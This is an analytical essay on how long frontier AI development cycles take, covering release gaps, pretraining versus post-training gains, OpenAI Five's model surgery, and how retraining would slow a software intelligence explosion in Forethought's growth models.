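Developers have more to test than they used to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, hacking, manipulation, loss of control and alignment, and outside testers helped in several of these areas. OpenAI had experts and outside organizations assess Astra's hacking ability. It also built a new benchmark from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months, because the model might have seen older ones in training. The benchmark included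 material from as late as August, so some of the evaluation took place within weeks of the launch. Many of these tests can run at the same time, which may be how developers have added so many and still shortened the stage.

The length of this stage is partly a choice. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing.

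Evaluation before a public release doesn't necessarily delay AI's contribution to AI research, since a developer's own staff can use a model before customers do. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment before using it internally, so even its researchers had to wait for some testing, but they had the model at least five weeks before anyone outside the company. The date of first internal use is more informative than the release date for forecasting how AI will speed up its own development, but developers publish it much less often.

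### Work that produces no release

Developers spend some of the time on models they never release. Google expected to ship Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026, but in early September its website still listed the model as "coming soon". Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal candidates because they didn't improve enough on the cheaper Flash models.

A discarded candidate may have taken a few weeks of post-training or a complete pretraining run, and the report doesn't specify which. If it took a complete pretraining run, that run and the successful one, done one after the other, could take twice as long as the successful run alone. Small runs reduce this risk, as described in the previous section, but they predict a model's average loss better than its usefulness.

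Over the same period, Google released four Flash models in 106 days. Judged by its number of releases, the company would have appeared to be moving unusually fast, even though progress on its flagship seemed to have stalled.

### The short gap before Gemini 4

The public dates for Gemini 4 are surprisingly close together. On about July 21, 2026, Google said, "We have started our most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4" (quoted in Constellation Research, *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4*). Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, announced the first model of the series on September 30 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A second post by Kavukcuoglu announced its general availability on October 13, about 84 days after the July statement.

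The forecasting company FutureSearch expected a much longer wait. In August, it gave a median date of June 15, 2027, for the general release of the flagship Gemini 4, with only a 10% chance of release before March 15, 2027. It treated July 21 as the start of pretraining and added typical times for evaluation and organizational delays. Argon came out five months before the March date.

Google most likely started the run well before mentioning it. Its statement, "We have started", gives no date. If pretraining took three months and later work took one month, as with GPT-5.5, Google would have had to begin by mid-June, only five weeks before the statement. Argon may also have come from a smaller or earlier run than the "most ambitious" one, or Google may have pretrained it in well under three months, which its computing capacity might allow. The public dates don't show which explanation is correct,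 so they are poor evidence that frontier training has become much shorter.

### How much of the gap is training

In March 2025, Forethought assumed that frontier models come one to two years apart and that training takes about 3 months of that time. The dates above allow a rough test of that gap. For Google and Anthropic, the test uses the main numbered generations, with Mythos Preview as the successor to Claude 4. For OpenAI, it uses the models with the best evidence of new pretraining.

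| From | To | Gap in months | Share of the gap if training takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | 23.5 | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-5.5 | 14 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | 4.4 | 68% |
| Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 2.0 | 12 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon | 11 | 27% |
| Claude 3 | Claude 4 | 14 | 21% |
| Claude 4 | Claude Mythos Preview | 11 | 27% |

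Forethought's range fits the earlier gaps well. Later gaps have mostly been at or just below the range's lower end, and a two-year gap now looks out of date. The true gaps between base models are probably even shorter. Counting GPT-4o would split OpenAI's first gap into gaps of 14 and 9.5 months, and counting Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 would raise Google's generations from four to six.

Training time limits progress more when the gap between models is shorter. If the stages ran strictly one after another, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup from faster research at 8x for a two-year gap, about 3.7x for an 11-month gap, and about 1.5x for the 4.4 months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

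That last figure is almost certainly too low, because OpenAI probably worked on the two models partly at the same time. Thompson estimates that Astra's pretraining ran from about January to July 2026. If so, it lasted around six months, longer than the gap between the two releases, and began before GPT-5.5 had finished training. Thompson doesn't explain on his page how he arrived at these dates, so they are weak evidence about the length of the run. But some overlap is hard to avoid on any plausible schedule, because after GPT-5.5's pretraining ended in March, OpenAI had about four months to pretrain another model and post-train it far enough to produce new mathematics by August 1.

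The 3-month figure for training is also less certain than it was in 2025, because the leading developers no longer disclose how long their runs take. If Astra really needed six months, Forethought's figure for training time was too low for the newest models, while its figure for the gap between generations was becoming too high. Both errors would make Forethought underestimate the share of the cycle that training takes.

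### Faster releases without faster training

The time between two releases depends on when each model finished training and on how long the developer then took to release it:

gap between releases = gap between the ends of training + change in the time from training to release

Suppose two models finish pretraining 12 months apart. The developer releases the first 7 months after pretraining, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and the second after 1 month. The releases are then 6 months apart, even though pretraining runs finish no more often. This gain happens only once, because if the next model finishes pretraining another 12 months later and also takes a month to release, the gap returns to 12 months.

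Staggered runs, discussed earlier with Amdahl's law, can keep shortening the gap between model generations for longer, because models finish more often even though each takes just as long to train.

A developer can also release several models from one generation. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026, or one every 12 days. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, describes the four, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, as different trade-offs between speed and depth. They could all come from one large pretraining run and some smaller ones alongside it. Google had released the four earlier Flash models about five weeks apart, so finally having a new flagship was a bigger change than the faster pace, which Faisal calls a sharp change from Google's slower releases before.

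Updates to an existing base model, which need no new pretraining, are probably the main reason that OpenAI's releases come every eight weeks.

### Whether AI has shortened the cycle

AI now does much of the work at the leading developers, so its effect should appear first in the stages that are mostly research and coding. Google has published the most direct assessment, but its statements seem to conflict.

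Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. On November 29, Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster release schedule. According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu made the remarks to the Financial Times and did not say that the process runs on its own.

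The two statements conflict partly because they are about different things. Kavukcuoglu was talking about help with designing models, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging, which can be valuable without making the whole process much faster. Suppose writing code takes up 2 months of an 11-month cycle and AI makes it three times as fast. The cycle then drops to about 9.7 months, a saving of 12%. Researchers would notice a big difference in their daily work, but outsiders would struggle to detect it in the release dates. AI help can also improve the model instead of shortening the schedule, if the team uses the saved time to test more ideas before the same deadline.

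The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, though about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Despite this rise, Google found no significant acceleration overall. Coding speed therefore probably did not hold back the cycle, although some of the effect may take longer to appear because Google had presumably already made many of the design decisions for Gemini 4 by April.

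The two statements are harder to reconcile on the causes of recent gains. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in October that Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. Less than two months later, Kavukcuoglu gave much of the credit to AI. Three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after the report, so he may have had newer evidence. But the report is a formal assessment backed by data, while the interview was with an executive whose parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. The report deserves more weight, though Google also has some reason to be cautious in it, since finding rapid acceleration would call for stronger safeguards.

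The dates also support the report, at least for Google. Google's last two numbered generations each took about 11 months, so any help from AI has not visibly shortened the gap between generations.

Anthropic has reported a much larger change in output. A reader commenting on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter quotes the company as saying that its engineers now ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The reader objects that this only shows "lines of code go up", which is fair as far as cycle length is concerned. Claude 3 and Claude 4 were 14 months apart, so an eightfold speedup would have cut the next gap to less than two months, but it was about 11 months.

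OpenAI's cycle is the most likely to have actually become shorter. The company went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra in 4.4 months, and an August 2026 TIME article that Thompson quotes describes Astra implementing an experimental idea in OpenAI's code, running the experiment and returning the results. The article also says Astra can take a research paper and do work that used to take a researcher a week. But Astra can't have done much to speed up its own pretraining, which was over or nearly over before the model could do such work. Earlier models may have helped. New data centers, overlapping runs and a short final stage also helped, but OpenAI has published nothing that would separate the effects of these factors. The first generation that Astra could have helped design from the beginning would have started pretraining in the second half of 2026.

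## Improving a model without training a new one

A developer can improve a model without starting again from random weights, either by training the existing model further or by changing only the software around it. The third premise, that each new generation needs a full training run, is true by definition if a generation means a new base model. But the need for a full run limits progress only if most progress comes from new base models.

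### Measuring improvements in units of compute

Improvements of this kind are hard to compare, because one may raise a math score and another a coding score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is

C′ ÷ C

where C is the compute used to train the improved model, and C′ is the compute that an unimproved model would need to reach the same score. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a little extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, math and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least 20.

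Most of the surveyed improvements had gains above 5. The table lists some examples, with the one-time compute each required as a share of the original training compute.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the use of tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompts to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
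| A program that runs the model as an agent | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Further training on clean science and math text | About 5 on science, over 67 on math | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

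One percent of the compute in a 90-day run would take the same cluster less than a day. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, a gain equivalent to five times the compute equals a year of that growth, and a gain equivalent to 20 times the compute equals about 22 months.

But these gains are much narrower than those from more pretraining. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 on tests of instruction following and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues also relied on results from other papers, left out the cost of human labor, and had little confidence in any single estimate.

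The gains can't simply multiply either, since ten independent fivefold gains would amount to nearly 10 million times the compute. Some do combine well. On two math tests, further training on math text was worth over 67 times the compute, and adding a vote among many answers raised that to over 2,000 times. How much a developer could gain by combining all the methods was unknown in 2023, and the survey covers models weak enough for simple tricks to help a lot.

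### More training on the same base model

RL has since become the most important way to improve an existing base model. It reuses everything the model learned in pretraining. The disclosed RL runs lasted from less than a day to about three weeks.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on three tests of science and math. On the same chips, that increase would lengthen a three-month run to two and a half years.

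In a round-number example from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), a developer that used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The estimated saving is rough because it rests on limited data and varies between tests. Reasoning models also write far more text before they answer, so users pay for part of the gain every time they run the model.

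Other evidence is consistent with large gains from improving existing models. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If the compute used in the largest runs had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased about 56-fold over that period. But some of these models' improvement over GPT-4 must come from better pretraining methods and data, which usually do require a new run.

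A long RL run can also supply several releases. Interconnects describes how a developer can take a saved copy of the model partway through RL, give it a short round of training on human preferences and safety, and release it while the main run continues. Users would then see steady improvement without a new base model.

Continued pretraining is more useful for adding knowledge. The model keeps predicting tokens, but in newer or more specialized text. The further training on science and math in the table is an example. At 10% of the original compute, it would add about nine days to a 90-day run on the same cluster, much more than the other improvements but far less than starting over.

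### Enlarging a trained model

More training can't give a model more parameters. To make a trained model bigger without losing what it has learned, a developer can add new units whose outputs the rest of the network ignores at first:

new output = (old weights × old units) + (0 × new units) = old output

At first, the enlarged model behaves exactly like the old one. Training then changes the zeros to other values wherever the new units are useful. In sparse upcycling, a related method, the developer copies a block of an ordinary model several times and uses the copies as the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Further training makes the copies specialize.

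Reusing an old model is unlikely to save more compute than it took to train that model, so as runs grow, the possible saving becomes a smaller share of the new run. If each generation uses five times the compute of the one before, perfect reuse would save 20% of the new run's compute, or 18 days of a 90-day run.

### OpenAI Five

The fullest record of a team altering a model instead of restarting comes from OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes training it by RL from June 2018 to April 2019. Over those ten months, the game's publisher changed the rules, and the team kept changing the model's inputs, available actions and network.

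The team called these changes "surgery" and made over twenty of them, about one every two weeks. The biggest, in August 2018, enlarged the model from 44 million parameters to 157 million, mostly by doubling its memory component. The zero method doesn't work for that component, because its units feed back into one another and new units that started at zero would have stayed identical. The team instead gave the new weights small random values, as large as it could make them without noticeably hurting the model's play. After each surgery, it ran the system for several hours with a learning rate of zero, so that the optimizer's running averages could adjust before any weights changed.

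After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, the team trained a second agent from scratch in a run called Rerun, using the final versions of the game, the network and the code.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 10 months, including 180 days of training | About 2 months |
| Compute for updating the weights | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

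If the team had restarted after each of twenty major surgeries, and each new run had taken two months, as Rerun did, the project would have lasted 20 × 2 = 40 months instead of 10. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive and say they would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. Their list of successful surgeries and major game updates has only 15 dates, which would lower the estimate to 30 months, and early versions would not have needed two months of training just to test a new input. The saving was still clearly large, since the game changed eight days before the championship match and no run from scratch could have caught up in time.

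Rerun is evidence in favor of training a new model. Once the design was settled, starting over took a fifth of the compute used for the older model and produced a better player, which was still improving when the team stopped training it. The older model had leveled off at a lower skill, and the paper doesn't establish why. But Rerun depended on what the team had learned from ten months of training the older model, so it doesn't show that they should have restarted sooner. Surgery let the team avoid most restarts, though one was still worth doing at the end.

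It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. OpenAI Five was tiny by today's standards and had no pretraining. Much of the surgery also dealt with changes in the game, whereas the rules of language don't change every few months.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student reuses the teacher's abilities but usually needs its own base model. In the 2023 survey, a small model trained on a larger one's explanations gained about tenfold for 2.5% of its training compute.

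Distillation can quickly give a model an ability that another model already has, but it is a poor way to create a new ability because somebody has to train the teacher first. It still helps the frontier indirectly. Microsoft AI used it to combine its RL specialists in one model, and a developer can use a large model that is too expensive to sell to improve a smaller, cheaper one. Epoch AI points out that this makes training compute hard to define, since the small model's total could arguably include all the compute used for the large one.

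### Tools, speed and memory

Changes to the software around a model need no training and can reach users within days. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a spring 2026 interview, Brockman said that progress was now about the "harness" as well as the model. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and information and manages its work. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of its coding product, Codex. Together, the new model and the updated harness completed a set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol had, but the company didn't say how much of the speedup came from each.

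Some of these methods take more time per task, while others only need more chips. A model can make a hundred attempts at a problem at once, so choosing the best one adds little delay. Reasoning step by step lengthens the answer, so the user has to wait longer.

Faster inference lets a model finish work sooner without changing its weights. According to *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra发布，欢迎来到AGI时代* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, Astra's Fast Mode runs 2.5 times as fast as its standard mode for twice the price. Ten hours of writing and reasoning would take four. Fast Mode doesn't make the model more capable, but a model doing AI research 2.5 times as fast can finish more experiments during a training run, at least when it isn't waiting for the experiments themselves to run.

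Learning during use is the least developed route. People get better at a job by doing it, but a released model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains it again. Products partly make up for this by storing notes. ChatGPT can refer to past conversations, and 杨 reports an experimental Codex feature that lets Astra take notes when it runs out of room for text and search what it read earlier. This helps with the details of one project or person. Interconnects argues that this kind of memory could help a great deal, but that a model whose weights improve from experience would take a scientific breakthrough that nobody can schedule. If that breakthrough came, the gap between training a model and using it would largely disappear, and much of the third premise would no longer hold.

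### OpenAI's reuse of older base models

OpenAI may have kept its main models at or near the frontier for almost two years without widely deploying a new full-scale base model. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in November that the company had completed no successful training run for such a model since GPT-4o, released in May 2024. OpenAI had released o1, o3 and GPT-5 in the meantime. The gap lasted until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, which counts that model as the first since GPT-4.5 with a completely new base.

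The two reports seem to conflict over GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025 and had a new base model, but they are compatible if GPT-4.5 doesn't count as broadly deployed. Neither rules out smaller pretraining runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 came from heavy post-training of a model smaller than GPT-4.5, but doesn't say whether that model was new.

Outside analysts disagree about GPT-5.2 as well. Its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data runs up to, is 11 months later than GPT-5.1's. OpenAI could have trained a new base model or continued pretraining the old one on recent text, and it hasn't confirmed either. Brockman said that GPT-5.5 was a new pretrain, but that doesn't establish what the models before it were built on.

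The reasons for reusing an old base were mostly economic. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies didn't have enough computing power to do all the pretraining, post-training and serving of users they wanted, or enough of it in one place for a much larger run. OpenAI could have waited another year for a bigger GPT-5, but according to Epoch AI, it was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. RL was also easier to develop on small models. Epoch AI says each experiment on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute.

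Development was still expensive even though the final run cost less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* also argues for reuse on budget grounds. If half of a training budget goes to post-training, the other half may only be enough to train a base model about as large as the one the developer already has. Training a new one then makes sense only if the old one is unsatisfactory.

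If the reports are right, they are strong evidence that some important advances don't need a full run. Reasoning models and coding agents that people used for real work both arrived between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But OpenAI also lost ground in that period. Patel and colleagues treat Google's Gemini 3 as the state of the art in late 2025 and contrast its successful pretraining with OpenAI's record. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had been in a "Code Red" since at least December 2025 as Anthropic won business customers. Brockman instead said OpenAI fell behind in coding because it had trained on programming competitions and neglected messy, real codebases. He said the company had caught up by fixing this before GPT-5.5 came out. He is OpenAI's president and not a neutral judge, but if his account is right, OpenAI fell behind in coding because of its post-training and caught up by improving it.

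### Whether the gains run out

RL can only strengthen behavior that a model already produces now and then. In a method such as GRPO, if every attempt at a task fails, all the attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

which is 81% when p is 10%, but only 1.6% when p is 0.1%. A better base model raises p on hard tasks and so gives RL more to work with. On this view, each base model sets a ceiling, and RL approaches it.

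Researchers disagree about how firm the ceiling is. One test is to give the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem. If the base model eventually solves every problem that the RL-trained model can, RL has made the model more reliable without extending the range of problems it can solve. But reliability matters a lot on long tasks, where one mistake can ruin hours of work. Developers can also raise the ceiling by increasing the difficulty of training tasks in stages, because a model that has mastered easier tasks succeeds more often on slightly harder ones. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic alone raised the fitted ceiling, so at least some of the limit came from the training method and not from what the model had learned in pretraining.

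A firmer limit is that RL compute can catch up with pretraining compute only once. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started with a hundredth of pretraining's compute would match it in eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than another year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

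Further training can also damage what a model already knows, a problem called forgetting. A version of this happened to OpenAI Five when the team suddenly gave the model control over one decision that a script had handled before. The model made that decision badly and changed its whole strategy to suit games in which everyone made it badly, so its overall skill dropped. The team fixed this by introducing the change in a small share of games, increasing the share gradually, and slowing down if skill fell. Developers of language models can similarly mix older material into the new training data. Forgetting therefore mostly adds time and compute to further training rather than preventing it, although a model that has been through many rounds of changes may still end up worse than one trained from scratch, as OpenAI Five did.

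Changes of architecture are harder to make without training a new model. The methods that preserve a model's behavior work by adding parts, and Berner and colleagues mostly couldn't remove any. Their model kept receiving obsolete inputs, set to constant values, until the end of the run. It is similarly hard to give an existing language model a new way of splitting text into tokens, or a layer design that suits newer chips. Distillation can carry an old model's skills into a new architecture, but the new model still needs its own pretraining to learn them efficiently.

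In 2026 the leading developers went back to larger pretraining runs. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and Google pretrained Gemini 4. GPT-6 Astra was trained on over 100,000 chips in Texas, according to 李's *欢迎进入AGI时代*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The report describes the training as one of OpenAI's largest efforts so far but doesn't specify how the computation was split between pretraining and RL. Astra costs about 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests a larger model, though prices also reflect what customers will pay.

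Developers may have returned to large runs because gains on the old base models were running out, or because new data centers had ended the chip shortage that made them postpone those runs. A developer with enough chips to train a new base model and keep improving existing ones has no reason to choose between them. Brockman described the two as stages of one process, in which a new base model is the foundation and its first release is only an early version of what later training will produce.

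OpenAI's history suggests that a developer can put off the next full run for at least 18 months, if Patel and colleagues are right about GPT-4o, and possibly for 23. But RL was growing from almost nothing during that period, which can't happen again. A developer that tried the same in 2027 would probably fall behind sooner, unless it found another method as productive as RL was in 2024.

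## Retraining in models of a software intelligence explosion

If AI took over all AI research, the developer would probably still need new base models from time to time. The objection from retraining is that a software intelligence explosion (SIE) would therefore be delayed by months for each new model. Eth and Davidson add that the delay would be worse if each generation could only create a successor somewhat more intelligent than itself, because the process would then need many generations, and each may need its own long run.

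Retraining matters here only if software progress would otherwise accelerate, which depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The usual measure is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1, AI labor grows faster than the research needed for the next improvement, and progress speeds up. Progress slows down when r is below 1, even if training takes no time. Eth and Davidson's best guess from past data is that r is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because the chips are fixed in a software intelligence explosion (SIE). They put the chance of an SIE under those conditions at 30–60%.

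### How many doublings it takes to double the pace

The retraining analysis from Forethought, by Tom Davidson, asks how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. In the simplest growth model,

pace ∝ AI research labor ÷ cumulative research

With fixed chips, labor grows in proportion to software efficiency. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 1.25, five doublings of efficiency provide 32 times as much labor but require only 16 times as much cumulative research, so the pace of progress doubles. In general, the pace doubles after r ÷ (r − 1) doublings of efficiency. Forethought's median estimate of this number is about 5, but it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

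Retraining adds a second stage to each cycle, so the developer has to halve the length of both stages to double the overall pace. Forethought's solution is to use five doublings of efficiency to make the AI more capable, which doubles the pace of research, and a sixth to train an equally capable AI with half the compute, in half the time. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of every five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive scenario, where one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining raises the number to two.

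Six looks too low because the sixth doubling also takes research and makes the next improvement harder to find. The table shows the calculation for r = 1.25.

| Doublings of software efficiency | AI labor | Cumulative research | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, with no retraining | 32× | 16× | 2× |
| 6, with one spent on shorter runs | 32× | 28× | 1.15× |
| 10, with one spent on shorter runs | 512× | 256× | 2× |

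In this model, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from five to ten, instead of adding just one. It adds just one only in the aggressive scenario, where ideas never get harder to find. Ten is still finite, so the calculation supports Forethought's main conclusion that retraining alone would not stop progress from accelerating, provided that runs can keep getting shorter.

### The spreadsheet model

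Forethought also built two simple spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without, to estimate how long an SIE would last. Each calculates the time until the model's singularity, when software becomes infinitely good, although real software would reach some limit first.

The model starts just after a developer has trained an AI that can do all AI research. That run took 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times the compute used for Grok 4. Algorithms are already becoming twice as efficient roughly every month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the spreadsheet with retraining, the developer then uses half of the chips from the training run to search for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI. In the spreadsheet without retraining, the developer uses all of them to search for better algorithms, and every improvement takes effect immediately. Forethought considers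 this immediate effect realistic for better prompts, tools and inference, and perhaps for fine-tuning.

The delay comes from the AI's earlier training. In Forethought's example, training methods are four times as efficient after 60 days, but the AI's total effective compute has grown only 1.6-fold, because most of its training used the old methods. The total reaches 2.5 times its starting value after 100 days and 13 times after 200. (The accompanying text gives a 100-fold gain after 200 days, which doesn't match the spreadsheet's figures.)

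The table gives the months until the singularity, with the slowdown from retraining in brackets. N is the number of times software must double before its pace of improvement doubles. The initial doubling time is calculated with AI labor fixed at its starting level.

| N | Initial doubling time | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 (3.4×) | 16 (2×) |
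| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 (3.2×) | 10 (2×) |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 (3×) | – |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 (3.5×) | 3.2 (2.5×) |

In the main case, where N is 3, retraining lengthens the time to the singularity from 5 months to 16, or to 10 if the first run takes only 30 days. This case is more aggressive than Forethought's own median of about 5 doublings, which no row covers.

Forethought published these results in two tables that define N differently. The table for 100-day runs defines it as above, while the table for 30-day runs defines it as the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research, which is r. Only the first definition fits the results, because the times get longer as N rises, whereas a higher r would mean faster progress. The times without retraining are the same in both tables, which suggests that N means the same thing in both. Under the first definition, the values of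 N also correspond to round values of r (1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3).

From these figures, Forethought concludes that an SIE is unlikely to finish in under 10 months if the first training run takes 100 days. It considers such a fast SIE much more plausible if runs have already shortened to a month or less. Neither spreadsheet combines retraining with gains that need no new run, such as better post-training or faster inference. Those gains could allow a much quicker SIE.

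### Why the spreadsheet shows a larger slowdown

A threefold delay is much larger than the 20% delay in the theoretical analysis. Forethought attributes the difference to the length of the first run. The theory assumes that runs get shorter as progress speeds up. If they had shortened in proportion, a tenfold increase in pace would have cut a 100-day run to 10 days. The spreadsheet instead starts with fast research and a long training run, as might happen if a developer automated research suddenly.

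The results for 30-day runs support this explanation, but the slowdown is still about twofold. The remaining gap is close to what the corrected count predicts, since ten doublings take about twice as long as five from the same starting pace. For a gradual transition, a slowdown of about 2 times therefore seems a better estimate than 1.2 times. For a sudden transition, the better estimate seems to be about 3 times. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 3 for the same effect.

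The known durations of frontier runs show little sign yet of the shortening that the theory requires. Runs could still get shorter, because faster progress reduces the length of the longest run worth doing, as Eth and Davidson also note.

The spreadsheet also makes retraining easier than the phrase "retraining from scratch" suggests, because it keeps adding training to the same AI and assumes that this AI can adopt each new method as soon as researchers find it. Some changes of architecture need a fresh start, and a model partway through a fresh run can't help with research as well as the one it will replace. Ege Erdil, who also worked on the data movement limits described earlier, made a version in which every new model starts from scratch. Forethought links to it but doesn't report its results. The delay would probably be longer in that version, especially early on, when the old training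 still makes up most of the AI's effective compute. By day 200, the original run accounts for only about 8% of the total in Forethought's example, so discarding it would make little difference.

### Shrinking cycles and a fixed minimum

Suppose the first cycle of research and training takes 12 months and each later cycle is 20% shorter than the one before. The total is

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

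In theory, infinitely many generations fit into five years. Eth and Davidson apply the same calculation to training runs alone. With a first run of two months, infinitely many runs would take 20 months in total if each took 90% as long as the one before, or 8 months if each took 75% as long.

A developer can use gains in training efficiency both to shorten its runs and to improve its models. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times more efficient. The developer uses a factor of 3 to shorten the run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful system.

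Summing the doubling times also converts the earlier counts into months. If the pace doubles after every five doublings of software, each doubling takes 2^(−1/5), or 87%, as long as the previous one. With a first doubling of one month, all the doublings together take 7.7 months. The total rises to 9.2 months if the pace doubles after every six doublings, and to 14.9 months if it doubles after every ten.

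All these totals are finite only because the cycles can become arbitrarily short. If every cycle takes at least a fixed time m, n cycles take at least n × m, which grows without limit as n increases. The next table applies different minimums to the 12-month example. Three months is the typical length of the largest known runs. The other two values are the shortest efficient run and the minimum set by latency for a frontier-sized run in late 2026, as estimated earlier.

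| Minimum cycle | Month when cycles stop shrinking | Generations completed by month 60 | Generations per year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 47 | 11 | 4 |
| 6 weeks | 54 | 14 | about 9 |
| 1.5 days | Just before 60 | 29 | about 240 |
| None | – | Unlimited | – |

For the first four years, a three-month minimum changes almost nothing. After that, it limits the developer to one generation's improvement every three months. Even so, if each generation brought a fivefold gain in effective compute, effective compute would grow 625-fold a year. Each generation might also bring a larger gain than the last, because more capable AIs would do more research in the same three months. Progress would then keep accelerating even though cycles no longer shortened. A fixed minimum therefore rules out a singularity in a finite time but does not by itself make progress slow.

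The technical minimum for a training run could limit how short the cycle gets, but it falls as the run gets smaller, so it wouldn't stay at 1.5 days if each new run needed less compute. Safety tests, repairs after faults, and RL tasks that have to wait for a laboratory result could also set a minimum, and these may not shrink with compute.

### Whether half the compute takes half the time

All of the hopeful results above assume that a run needing half the compute can finish in half the time. On a fixed number of chips, this is true as long as utilization stays the same, which depends on how the compute is reduced.

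If a new method reaches the same performance with half the data, the run needs half as many steps of the same size and takes half as long. If the method instead halves the compute per step, for example by using a smaller model, the number of steps may not change. Utilization then drops, so the run becomes less than twice as fast.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formulas give a rough estimate of the limit when both the model and its training data shrink. The duration of the shortest efficient run is proportional to the square root of compute, so halving the compute shortens the run by only 29%. The table starts from the projected frontier run for November 2026 at the largest known site.

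| Compute (FLOP) | Time on the site at 40% utilization | Shortest efficient run on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 80 days | 42 days |
| 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 40 days | 29 days |
| 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 20 days | 21 days |
| 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 10 days | 15 days |

The assumption holds for about two halvings, which would bring an 80-day run down to 20 days. After that, the developer would have to accept poor utilization or use fewer chips. If each further halving of compute cut the time by only 29%, halving the time would take two doublings of efficiency instead of one. In the growth model with r = 1.25, the pace would double after every 15 doublings of software instead of every 10. Progress would still accelerate, but about three times more slowly than with no retraining.

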